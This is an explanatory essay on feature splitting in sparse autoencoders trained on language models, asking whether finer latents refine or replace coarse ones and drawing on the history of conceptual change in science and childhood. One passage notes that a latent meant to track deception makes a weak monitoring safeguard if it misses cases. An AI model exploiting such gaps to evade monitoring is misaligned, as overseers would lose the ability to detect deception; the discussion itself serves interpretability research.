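# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as evidence on whether finer concepts refine or replace coarse ones

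## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why does feature splitting bear on how concepts change?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs the larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few units from a long list. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers lengthen the list, several units with narrower meanings often appear in place of one with a broad meaning. They call this feature splitting. It resembles a student who knew only "mathematics" learning to tell algebra from geometry, so it may offer some evidence about what happens to old concepts when a learner acquires finer ones. The strength of that evidence depends on what an SAE is and what its training rewards.

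### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer with 512 neurons, so each activation there was a list of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

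Looking at one neuron at a time mostly fails to find meaning in the list. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and they seem to be common in language models.

A better candidate is a direction in the space, which may involve many neurons at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, the form that later work builds on. Call a property of the input that the model represents a feature: "this is French", for instance. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$, and the activation $h$ is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength $f_i$:

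$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

The best-known early evidence that concepts are stored as directions came from word vectors. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also had reason to expect this structure because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, while a concept stored another way would take more steps to read.

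In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but accepts that directions approximate many human-readable features well. Lee and colleagues complain that hardly any result could refute the weak version. SAEs need a version between the two. An SAE can use only straight directions, so where a model uses a circle, the SAE can at best cover it piece by piece.

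### More features than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and text surely has more than 512 features worth tracking. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent the extra features by letting directions overlap a little, which they called superposition. This is possible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, since a feature that is present makes every feature whose direction overlaps with it look faintly present too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom present together and interference stays low.

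Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such an arrangement by making a tiny network compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero, an operation called ReLU that is common in neural networks, gives 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If two features are present at strength 1, each reads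 as ½. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel, and the readings are the same as if no feature were present. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its neurons, even if every feature must be readable by a linear operation. But nobody knows how many features a trained language model actually has, so anyone who builds an SAE has to choose how many features it will list without knowing the right number, or whether there is one.

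### The autoencoder and its loss

Suppose activations really are sums of a few directions out of a great many. Then it should be possible to work backwards, from a large sample of activations to the directions, without naming any concept in advance. An SAE is an attempt at this. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

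$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training determines the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the vectors $d_i$. Each position $i$ in the long list is a *latent*. The encoder determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and its *decoder direction* $d_i$ is the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The number of latents is the *dictionary size*, or width. Many papers call latents "features", but a feature is something the model represents, and a latent is an estimate of a feature, possibly a bad one.

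Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Because the error is squared, this term falls most when the autoencoder captures whatever makes activations vary most. The second term keeps latent activity low by penalizing each latent in proportion to how strongly it fires. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

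Ideally, training would penalise the number of latents that fire on an input, known as L0. But L0 changes in whole-number jumps, and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so training penalises the sum of the sizes of the activations instead, known as L1. If four latents take the values 3, 0, 0 and 1, then L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. L1 falls when active latents fire more weakly, even if just as many fire, so training biases their values downward. L1 also falls if the decoder directions grow longer while the activations shrink to match, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Some later designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop L1 altogether. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest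 activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.

Neither term of the loss measures meaning or how the language model later uses the activation. Researchers have found that latents often make sense to people by testing them one at a time, reading the passages on which a latent fires and then intervening on it. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires on Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation, the model predicted Arabic text less well. Intervention is stronger evidence than reading passages, because the SAE's training did not use the model's output. Even so, Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after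 the fact.

The method also works on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so its size is not evidence that the model has 34 million features. Shi and colleagues make the more general point that researchers choose the dictionary size without knowing how many features the model has.

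### Comparing directions and probing for a concept

Anyone who wants to say that a latent in one dictionary corresponds to a latent in another needs a measure of resemblance. The usual choice is the *cosine similarity* of their decoder directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries, of 768 and 1,536 latents, for the same layer. One pair of latents, with a similarity of 0.99, fired strongly on the same inputs. A latent for the phrase "make sure" in the larger dictionary had no counterpart in the smaller one, where the most similar latents reached only about 0.3. Because similarity is a matter of degree, a researcher who wants a yes-or-no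 answer about whether two latents match has to choose a threshold.

A *linear probe*, unlike an SAE, starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects activations labelled for whether the concept is present and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. This gives a direction for a concept such as "French text", found independently of any dictionary, that SAE researchers can compare with latents. But the results depend heavily on the choice of concept. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes were trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead.

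A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues point out that a broad range of properties is linearly readable even in networks with random weights. A poor score is ambiguous too, because two rare features can share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. In that case, no linear reading can account for more than half the variance of either feature, but a reading that includes a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

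### From feature splitting to the question about concepts

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduces feature splitting with an example in which a latent for mathematics in a small dictionary splits into latents for algebra, geometry and so on in a larger one. The broad latent often seems to be missing from the larger dictionary, though one might expect it to remain with the narrow ones beneath it, since every passage of algebra is also a passage of mathematics.

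The question is whether a learner's coarse concepts stay usable once it acquires finer ones. They might survive as sums or groupings of the finer concepts, which would be refinement. Replacement would occur if the new concepts drew different boundaries, so that anything in the learner that once corresponded to the old concepts no longer existed.

Whether finer concepts refine or replace coarse ones matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because people state goals and prohibitions in coarse concepts such as harm, honesty or consent. A system that has learned finer concepts than its instructions use may or may not retain anything that matches those words. Chanin and colleagues raise a related worry about monitoring. A latent that appears to track deception is a poor safeguard if it fails to fire on some cases of deception.

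Feature splitting cannot directly show whether finer concepts refine or replace coarse ones, because **enlarging the dictionary leaves the language model unchanged**. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on a single layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. As the dictionaries grew, the average squared error of the reconstruction fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of latents active on a token rose only from about 35 to about 44. The larger dictionaries therefore described each activation with nearly as few latents, chosen from a much longer list. If a mathematics latent disappeared as the dictionaries grew, that would not mean the model had lost any concept of mathematics it had.

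Feature splitting is primarily a fact about descriptions of a fixed model. It can still be evidence about whether that model holds both coarse and fine structure at once, provided the split reflects the model and not just the terms of the autoencoder's loss. To find out whether a model keeps its earlier concepts as it learns more, researchers have to compare different models, or the same model at different points in training.

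## How can a refined concept be told from a replaced one?

To compare two dictionaries or two stages of a model, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a concept has survived. Let $C$ be the coarse concept, treated as a yes-or-no label on every token. Let $F$ be the set of new concepts, so that every token also has a list of the new concepts that apply to it. $C$ is *recoverable* from $F$ if it is a function of $F$, meaning that any two tokens with the same list also have the same label for $C$.

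The change from $C$ to $F$ is a *refinement* if $F$ adds finer distinctions and $C$ is still recoverable. It is a *replacement* if the new concepts divide cases along different lines, so that $C$ is no longer recoverable, or if the learner no longer uses $C$. These definitions overlap, since a change counts as both if an outsider can compute $C$ from $F$ but nothing in the learner ever does. Recoverability is therefore only the first of three tests.

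### The entropy test

The entropy $H(C)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about whether a token falls under $C$, for someone who knows only how common $C$ is. The conditional entropy $H(C\mid F)$ is the average uncertainty left for someone who also knows the new labels:

$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c) \qquad\qquad H(C\mid F) = \sum_f p(f)\,H(C\mid F=f)$$

$C$ is recoverable exactly when $H(C\mid F)=0$.

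Take 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are base64, a way of writing files and other data as long strings of letters and digits. (Real dictionaries contain latents for base64 too, but these numbers are invented.) One token in ten is base64, so

$$H(C) = 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 \text{ bits.}$$

In case one, $F$ divides the 100 tokens into base64 letters, base64 digits and base64 that encodes readable text. A token is base64 exactly when it has one of these three labels, so the old concept is their union. $F$ therefore determines $C$, and $H(C\mid F)=0$ however the 100 tokens divide among the labels.

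In case two, $F$ contains two concepts, random-looking strings in emails and random-looking strings in source code. Each covers 100 tokens, no token falls under both, and half of each group is base64. For the 200 tokens that have a label, base64 is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The other 800 are certainly not base64. So

$$H(C\mid F) = 0.2\times 1 + 0.8\times 0 = 0.2 \text{ bits,}$$

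and about 43 per cent of the original uncertainty remains.

The figure of 0.2 bits doesn't show whether a wider concept has absorbed base64 or a new boundary has divided it. If a single concept, "random-looking string", covered the same 200 tokens, the conditional entropy would still be 0.2 bits, because knowing whether a string came from an email or from source code doesn't help identify base64. To tell the two situations apart, one has to look at the base64 tokens alone. The single concept draws no distinction among them, whereas the two concepts of case two split them evenly, which is a distinction worth 1 bit.

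Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define feature splitting in much the same terms. They identify a concept with the set of inputs to which it applies, and compare that set with the inputs on which a latent fires. If a broad latent fires on the set $\theta$, it has split when

$$\theta \approx \theta_1\cup\theta_2\cup\dots\cup\theta_r,$$

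where the sets on the right belong to narrower latents and hardly overlap. Case one has this form and case two doesn't. On this definition every split is a refinement of the old latent, at least approximately, so the definition can't settle whether the families that researchers find in larger dictionaries are refinements. Somebody has to check that the narrow latents, taken together, fire where the broad one fired and nowhere else.

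### Why recoverability is a weak test

If each of the 1,000 tokens has its own label, then $H(C\mid F)=0$ for base64, but it is also zero for each of the $2^{1000}$ subsets of the tokens, including "tokens in even-numbered positions". Any sufficiently detailed description determines every coarse concept, including ones nobody ever had.

Large dictionaries come close to being such a description. Adding a concept to $F$ can never raise $H(C\mid F)$, and it usually lowers it a little. If the labels record exactly how strongly each latent fires, rather than only whether it fires, hardly any two tokens will share the same list. Researchers train dictionaries of different sizes separately, so a larger one is not simply a smaller one with additions, as Zhang and colleagues note, and the conditional entropy may rise from one size to the next. But with tens of thousands of latents and a modest number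 of labelled tokens, a low value is almost guaranteed.

The test becomes informative if the rule that recovers $C$ must be short and must work on tokens not used to find it. "Any of these three latents is active" is a short rule, while a table with one entry per token is long and can't be applied to new tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tried short rules for identifying concepts from the latents of an SAE trained on representations of photographs. They scored each rule by F1, which is 1 when a rule matches every example of the concept and nothing else. For the tench, a fish, the best single latent scored 0.446, while a rule requiring five chosen latents to all fire scored 0.768. A concept without a good latent of its own can therefore still be partly recoverable from a few others. The gain was much smaller for sentences from one-star reviews, where the best single latent scored 0.541 and three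 latents together scored 0.590.

### Represented and used

A coarse concept is *represented* if it has its own direction in the model. A linear probe is a natural test, but a probe that detects base64 doesn't show that base64 has its own direction. If base64 letters, base64 digits and encoded text each have a direction, the probe can detect base64 by adding the three directions together, even if those directions have nothing in common. A better test is to train the probe on two of the finer concepts and see whether it detects the third.

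Suppose base64 text splits into three finer concepts (letters, digits and encoded text) whose directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose also that tokens that are not base64 have no component along any of these directions. A probe trained on only letters and digits then has the direction $e_1+e_2$. It outputs 1 for letters and 1 for digits, but it misses encoded text, for which it outputs 0.

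Now suppose all base64 tokens also share a component $p$, of length 1 and perpendicular to the rest, so that the three activations are $p+e_1$, $p+e_2$ and $p+e_3$. The probe points along $2p+e_1+e_2$. Its output is 3 on letters, 3 on digits, 2 on encoded text and 0 on everything else, so it detects encoded text even though it wasn't trained on any.

In this second arrangement the cosine similarity between any two of the finer directions is ½. A shared component would thus produce a family of narrow latents with similar decoder directions. Such a family doesn't prove that there is a shared component, since latents that cover a circular feature piece by piece also resemble their neighbours. The probe should also do better on the trained model than on the same network with random weights.

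A coarse concept is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on its direction. Testing this requires an intervention, such as subtracting $p$ from the activations on base64 tokens and measuring how the model's predictions change. This turns an activation $p+e_1$ into $e_1$, so the difference between letters and digits remains. If the model relies on base64 as such, its predictions should get worse on all three kinds of token, and by more than if the researcher had subtracted a random direction of the same length. If only removing $e_1$, $e_2$ or $e_3$ makes a difference, the model uses the finer concepts but not the coarse one. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information along a second direction or recompute it in a later layer.

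A model must represent a concept to use it, but a concept it represents may still not be recoverable from a particular dictionary, because the SAE may have missed its direction. Latents may therefore fail the entropy test because of a flaw in the SAE, and only a probe or an intervention on the model itself can show whether that is the cause.

### Added kinds and reorganised hierarchies

The entropy test treats a concept as a set of cases. In *What changes in conceptual change*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) point out that what we take a concept to be largely determines which changes are possible. A set can split into two (*differentiation*), or two sets can merge (*coalescence*). Philosophers and psychologists who study how concepts change in science and in childhood have also looked at how concepts depend on one another and at their role in a theory.

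In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), the philosopher Paul Thagard pictured a body of knowledge as a network whose nodes are concepts and objects. Each link means that one thing is a kind, part or instance of another, or that a general rule connects them. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, list his kinds of change to this network from the mildest to the most radical. The mildest add an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") or a rule ("whales eat sardines"). The next add parts, kind-links ("a dolphin is a kind of whale") and new concepts, such as "narwhal".

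Radical changes alter the existing hierarchy of concepts. Darwin dropped the distinction between species and varieties, and he moved the human branch under animals. He also changed the principle of the whole hierarchy when he classified organisms by descent instead of form, which Thagard called tree-switching.

Added kinds are refinements in the sense of case one, and collapses and moved branches are candidates for replacement. Tree-switching is harder to classify. Bozdag and De Benedetto built a formal model that reproduces Thagard's other changes, but they left out tree-switching because it concerns how people interpret the network from outside. If two principles sort the same animals into the same groups, the entropy test can't detect a switch between them.

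The psychologist Susan Carey distinguished refinement from replacement by asking whether the old concept still has a role. *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) gives the example of a two-year-old who doesn't distinguish collies from poodles. When the child learns the breeds, the concept "dog" can keep the role it had before.

Her contrasting case is heat and temperature. Heat is an amount, so combining two cups of water adds their heat, but mixing a cup at 80 degrees Fahrenheit with a cup at 100 gives water at 90. Carey and Marianne Wiser studied the writings of the Academy of Florence on thermal phenomena from the seventeenth century. The academicians used a single variable, "degree of heat", which sometimes meant what is now called temperature and sometimes an amount of heat. Joseph Black later separated the two, and no theory since has used the fused concept.

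Carey warns that using a single word for two quantities is poor evidence of a fused concept. The academicians might have lacked one of the two concepts, or they might have had both and believed that the quantities always rose and fell together. Carey and Wiser ruled out both possibilities by examining the concept's role in the theory. A latent that fires on two things is also poor evidence of a fused concept, because the two may occur together in nearly all the text that the researcher sampled.

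Carol L. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Conceptual Change* makes Carey's criterion explicit. Adding subcategories to a category that people still use elaborates a structure. In differentiation proper, the parent concept is incoherent in the later theory and has no role there. Coalescence likewise does more than add a general category, because it unites things that people had thought fundamentally different. Thagard used both terms more loosely. In a passage reproduced in ISSS's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, he counts any distinction that produces two kinds as differentiation and any new superordinate kind as coalescence. An ordinary feature split is therefore a differentiation in Thagard's sense, but in Smith's sense only if the broad concept has also become useless.

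Carey argues that young children's concepts of life change in this stronger sense. Her daughter, aged three years and eight months, found it funny that statues aren't alive and yet she could see them, since her dead grandfather wasn't alive and she couldn't see him. Her concept of "not alive" did not distinguish between being dead, being inanimate and being absent or unreal. Asked for examples of things that aren't alive, preschool children name George Washington, monsters and pictures, but not tables or chairs. Their concept is therefore not the sum of the adult concepts "dead" and "inanimate". By about the age of ten, children have separated those two concepts and have also grouped animals and plants, which they once thought as different as animals and rocks, under "living thing". Carey holds that when such splits and mergers happen together, the old and new concepts can't be translated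 into each other.

### Phlogiston and the limits of translation

The chemical revolution is the textbook case of replacement. Thagard (2007), in *A estrutura conceitual da revolução química*, a Portuguese translation of his 1990 article, reconstructs the two conceptual networks involved. In Georg Stahl's 1723 system, bodies consist of a few simple "principles", including phlogiston, the principle of inflammability. Sulphur burns because it contains phlogiston, iron rusts by losing it, and breathing carries it out of the body. Ores are simpler than metals, and heating an ore with charcoal produces a metal because phlogiston from the charcoal joins the ore. Antoine Lavoisier reversed this account, holding that burning, rusting and breathing all take up oxygen and that a metal is simpler than its ore.

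In many passages, a modern chemist can work out what a phlogiston theorist was referring to. Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" sometimes meant oxygen and sometimes air enriched with oxygen. Carey, following the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, explains why replacing each use with the right modern phrase isn't translation. Priestley used one word because he believed that all dephlogisticated substances shared an essential property. After the replacements, every sentence refers to the right thing, but nothing explains why the sentences belong together, which leaves what Kuhn called "a disjointed text".

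The chemist's list of substitutions is like the description that gives every token its own label. It recovers each use of the old word, but the chemist still has no use for the old concept. Replacement in Kuhn's and Carey's sense is therefore closest to failing the test of use, which a concept can fail even when a long enough rule recovers it.

In his last years Kuhn traced the difficulty to the terms for kinds of things. McDonough (2003) describes Kuhn's "no-overlap principle", on which two kind terms may not share instances unless one kind includes the other, as "dog" includes "collie". If a new theory groups things differently, it can't just add its kinds to the old list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn thought that some of the new theory's statements would make no sense in the older vocabulary.

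Case two breaks the no-overlap principle. Base64 and "random-looking strings in emails" share 50 tokens, and neither includes the other, so on Kuhn's view they could not both be kinds in one taxonomy. Bozdag and De Benedetto's model has a similar restriction, since no concept in its hierarchies can have two unrelated parents.

A language model doesn't have this constraint. A direction for base64 and a direction for strings in emails can both be active on the same token. New concepts that cut across an old one don't have to replace it, so latents that cut across an old concept are weaker evidence of replacement than a new scientific vocabulary that does the same.

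Even the chemical revolution wasn't a complete replacement. Stahl and Lavoisier both gave burning, rusting and breathing a single explanation, so that grouping survived although phlogiston didn't. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial structural continuity between the two theories. Sankey, in *Taxonomic Incommensurability*, describes translation failure as local, affecting sets of terms defined through one another. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its meaning through two radical changes in the theory around it. Refinement and replacement therefore have to be judged concept by concept, because a theory or a model can keep some of its old concepts and lose others in the same change.

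### Latents that split, merge and move

In a dictionary of latents, parts of one concept can also fare differently. Suppose 60 of the 100 base64 tokens are letters and have a latent of their own, while the 40 digits fall under a general latent for digits that also fires on 160 other tokens. The letters are fully recoverable. A token under the digit latent has a one-in-five chance of being base64, which is 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Hence

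$$H(C\mid F) = 0.2\times 0.722 \approx 0.144 \text{ bits,}$$

or 31 per cent of the original 0.469. Part of the concept has split off cleanly and the rest has merged into something else.

Zhang and colleagues found many such irregularities in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They used concepts that nest by definition, such as tokens that begin with "st" and tokens that begin with "s". For each concept, they took the most selective latent that still fired on 70 per cent of its tokens, then checked whether the latents nested as the concepts did. Of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8 per cent had latents that nested in the same order as the concepts. In 39 per cent, both concepts had the same latent, as with "wa" and "w". In another 29 per cent, the two latents didn't nest, compared with only 1.4 per cent of cases with random subsets.

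Some concepts had moved to a different parent. The latent for "w" also tended to fire on tokens whose second letter was "w", so tokens beginning with "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t". The latent for "b" fired on getBean and listBox. Only 5 per cent of the latents chosen for single letters matched their letter closely.

Spelling may be an unfair test, because a language model may not sort tokens by first letter. Zhang and colleagues also looked for hierarchies without using labels, by matching each latent with a broader one that covered at least 70 per cent of its tokens. When the broader latent was fairly specific, it represented a more general category in 70 per cent of pairs. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But 87 per cent of the narrower latents had only a very broad latent above them, so many latents do not fit into such a hierarchy.

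The table sets out the signs to look for. Its third column assumes a short rule that works on fresh tokens.

| Change | What the latents do | Conditional entropy of the old concept | What to look for in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added kinds ("collie" under "dog") | Narrow latents appear, and the broad one still fires on all its cases | Zero | Removing the broad direction affects every subgroup |
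| Broad latent gone, family left | Narrow latents cover its old cases and no others | Zero | A probe trained on some subgroups works on the rest |
| Partial takeover (absorption) | The broad latent stays but is silent where a narrow one fires | Zero from both latents together, above zero from the broad one alone | A probe also finds the concept where the broad latent is silent |
| Collapse (species and varieties) | One latent fires on the cases of two old ones | Above zero for each old concept | Probes can no longer separate the two old concepts |
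| New boundaries (case two) | Each new latent fires on some old cases and some outside cases | Above zero | A failed probe suggests replacement; a successful one suggests that the dictionary missed the concept |
| Split and merger together (base64 letters and digits) | Some old cases get their own latent, and others join a different group | Above zero, but lower than for a full merger | Separate tests for the part that split off and the part that merged |
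| Moved branch ("tw" under "w") | A narrow latent falls under a different broad one | Zero for the narrow concept, often above zero for its old parent | Removing the old parent's direction no longer affects the narrow cases |
| Idle remnant (phlogiston) | No small group of latents matches the old concept | Above zero, though a very long rule would bring it near zero | No probe transfers between subgroups, and no single direction affects them all |

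## What happens to coarse features when the dictionary grows?

The three kinds of base64 text in the worked examples above come from Bricken and colleagues, who found them in a one-layer language model. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from that model. Because the model was the same for all of them, any difference between the dictionaries comes from their size, their training settings or chance.

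### One latent becomes several

In the dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64, and it seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents, none of which fired on all base64 text, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. One of the three preferred letters and another preferred digits. The researchers understood the third after noticing that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The strings that activated it most contained stretches that decoded to readable characters, while the top strings for the other two contained none. Before the researchers found these differences, the split had looked like a fault in the method, because all three latents seemed to respond to the same context.

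Together, the three new latents seem to fire wherever the old one did. A short rule can therefore recover base64 from them, as refinement requires, although the 4,096-latent dictionary no longer has a single latent for base64 as a whole.

The three latents also affect the model's predictions slightly differently. All three make much the same base64 tokens more likely to come next, except that the digit latent does little to promote further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. The tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits, such as 8 and 9, into the single token "89", so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. Knowing that the current token is a digit therefore helps to predict the next one, even in a random string.

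Latents for common words split much further. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. In the dictionary of 512, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted generic continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology promoted "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promoted "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

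Continuations that suit the context are some evidence, independent of the SAE's training, that the finer latents follow distinctions the model uses. Merely different continuations would be weak evidence, because any two decoder directions in a one-layer model will promote somewhat different words.

### Families that do not form a tree

Bricken and colleagues used a measure they call masked cosine similarity to trace which fine latents came from which coarse ones. For each pair, they took the tokens on which one latent is active and computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activation strengths on those tokens. They did the same for the tokens on which the other latent is active and kept the higher value.

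Restricting the comparison in this way makes it possible to detect a small part of a large whole. Suppose a broad latent fires at strength 1 on 10,000 tokens and a narrow one fires at strength 1 on 100 of them. Over all tokens, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 100}} = 0.1,$$

which suggests that they have little to do with each other. On the 100 tokens where the narrow latent fires, the two sets of strengths are identical and the similarity is 1. The drawback is that a latent that fires almost everywhere at a steady strength will score high against nearly any other.

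Bricken and colleagues linked two latents when the value exceeded about 0.4. They chose this cut-off to keep the graph small enough to display while still showing some of the richness of the splitting, so the exact number of links means little. They then followed three latents for technical writing from the smallest dictionary into the larger ones. They found that coarse latents both split and merge to form the finer ones, so the links do not form a tree, in which every fine latent would descend from exactly one coarse latent.

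The latents for "the" suggest how this happens. Small dictionaries tend to have latents that fire on one token in any context, or on any token in one context. One latent, for example, fired on the token "P" wherever it began a word, as in "Pattern". Larger dictionaries have latents for one token in one context, such as "the" in physics. If tokens are the columns of a grid and contexts are the rows, each of these latents is a cell. "The" in physics is in both the column for "the" and the row for physics, so it has two parents.

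A latent can have two parents without being a sign of replacement. Each cell lies wholly inside both its column and its row. If the cells leave no gaps, "the" is still the union of the cells in one column and "physics" the union of the cells in one row, so both remain recoverable, though the rule for "the" now has to list more than a hundred latents. This kind of merger also differs from the collapse of species and varieties, because "the" in physics covers only the cases that its two parents share.

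### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues observed splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet too. A latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of about 1 million latents became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The finer latents pointed in directions close to the original and represented more specific concepts. But the same region contained latents that had not split from anything. Both larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed unrelated.

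Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, lacked latents for some concepts the model knew. To test whether it had one for a given concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. By this test, the dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs. The model could list every borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them.

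How often a concept occurs in text largely determines whether it gets a latent. Templeton and colleagues tested between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each dictionary, they estimated how frequent a concept had to be before it was more likely than not to have a latent. That frequency was always slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}},$$

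where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that fire at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the total number of latents grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold. About 2 per cent of latents in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. Some of the dead latents may just be rare, since a latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would usually not fire in a sample of that size. Templeton and colleagues would expect to need about a billion live latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By the same reasoning, a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably have a latent in the largest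 dictionary but in neither of the others.

There are other reasons for caution. Templeton and colleagues measured a concept's frequency by searching for its bare name, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal. They trained the SAEs on text similar to Claude's training data, so they could not tell whether frequency matters in the model's training or only in the SAE's. A concept without its own latent may also still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

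The frequency rule suggests that splits and new latents may arise in the same way, as rarer concepts get latents in a growing dictionary. A new latent looks like part of a split if a broad latent already covered the concept's cases, and entirely new otherwise. Templeton and colleagues tested the rule on named things, so extending it to finer topics such as the eleven San Francisco latents is a conjecture. The rule also cannot explain why a broad latent would disappear, because a broad concept is at least as frequent as any of its parts.

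### SAE stitching

To separate new information from a finer description of old information, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary to another. They call the method SAE stitching. Because the reconstruction is a sum over latents, a researcher can take a term out of one dictionary's sum and add it to another's. If $S$ is the set of latents kept from the small dictionary and $T$ the set taken from the large one, the stitched reconstruction is

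$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j\in T} f'_j(x)\,d'_j,$$

where $f'_j$ and $d'_j$ are the activations and decoder directions of the large dictionary. The offset $b$ is a weighted average of the two dictionaries' own offsets, which hardly differ.

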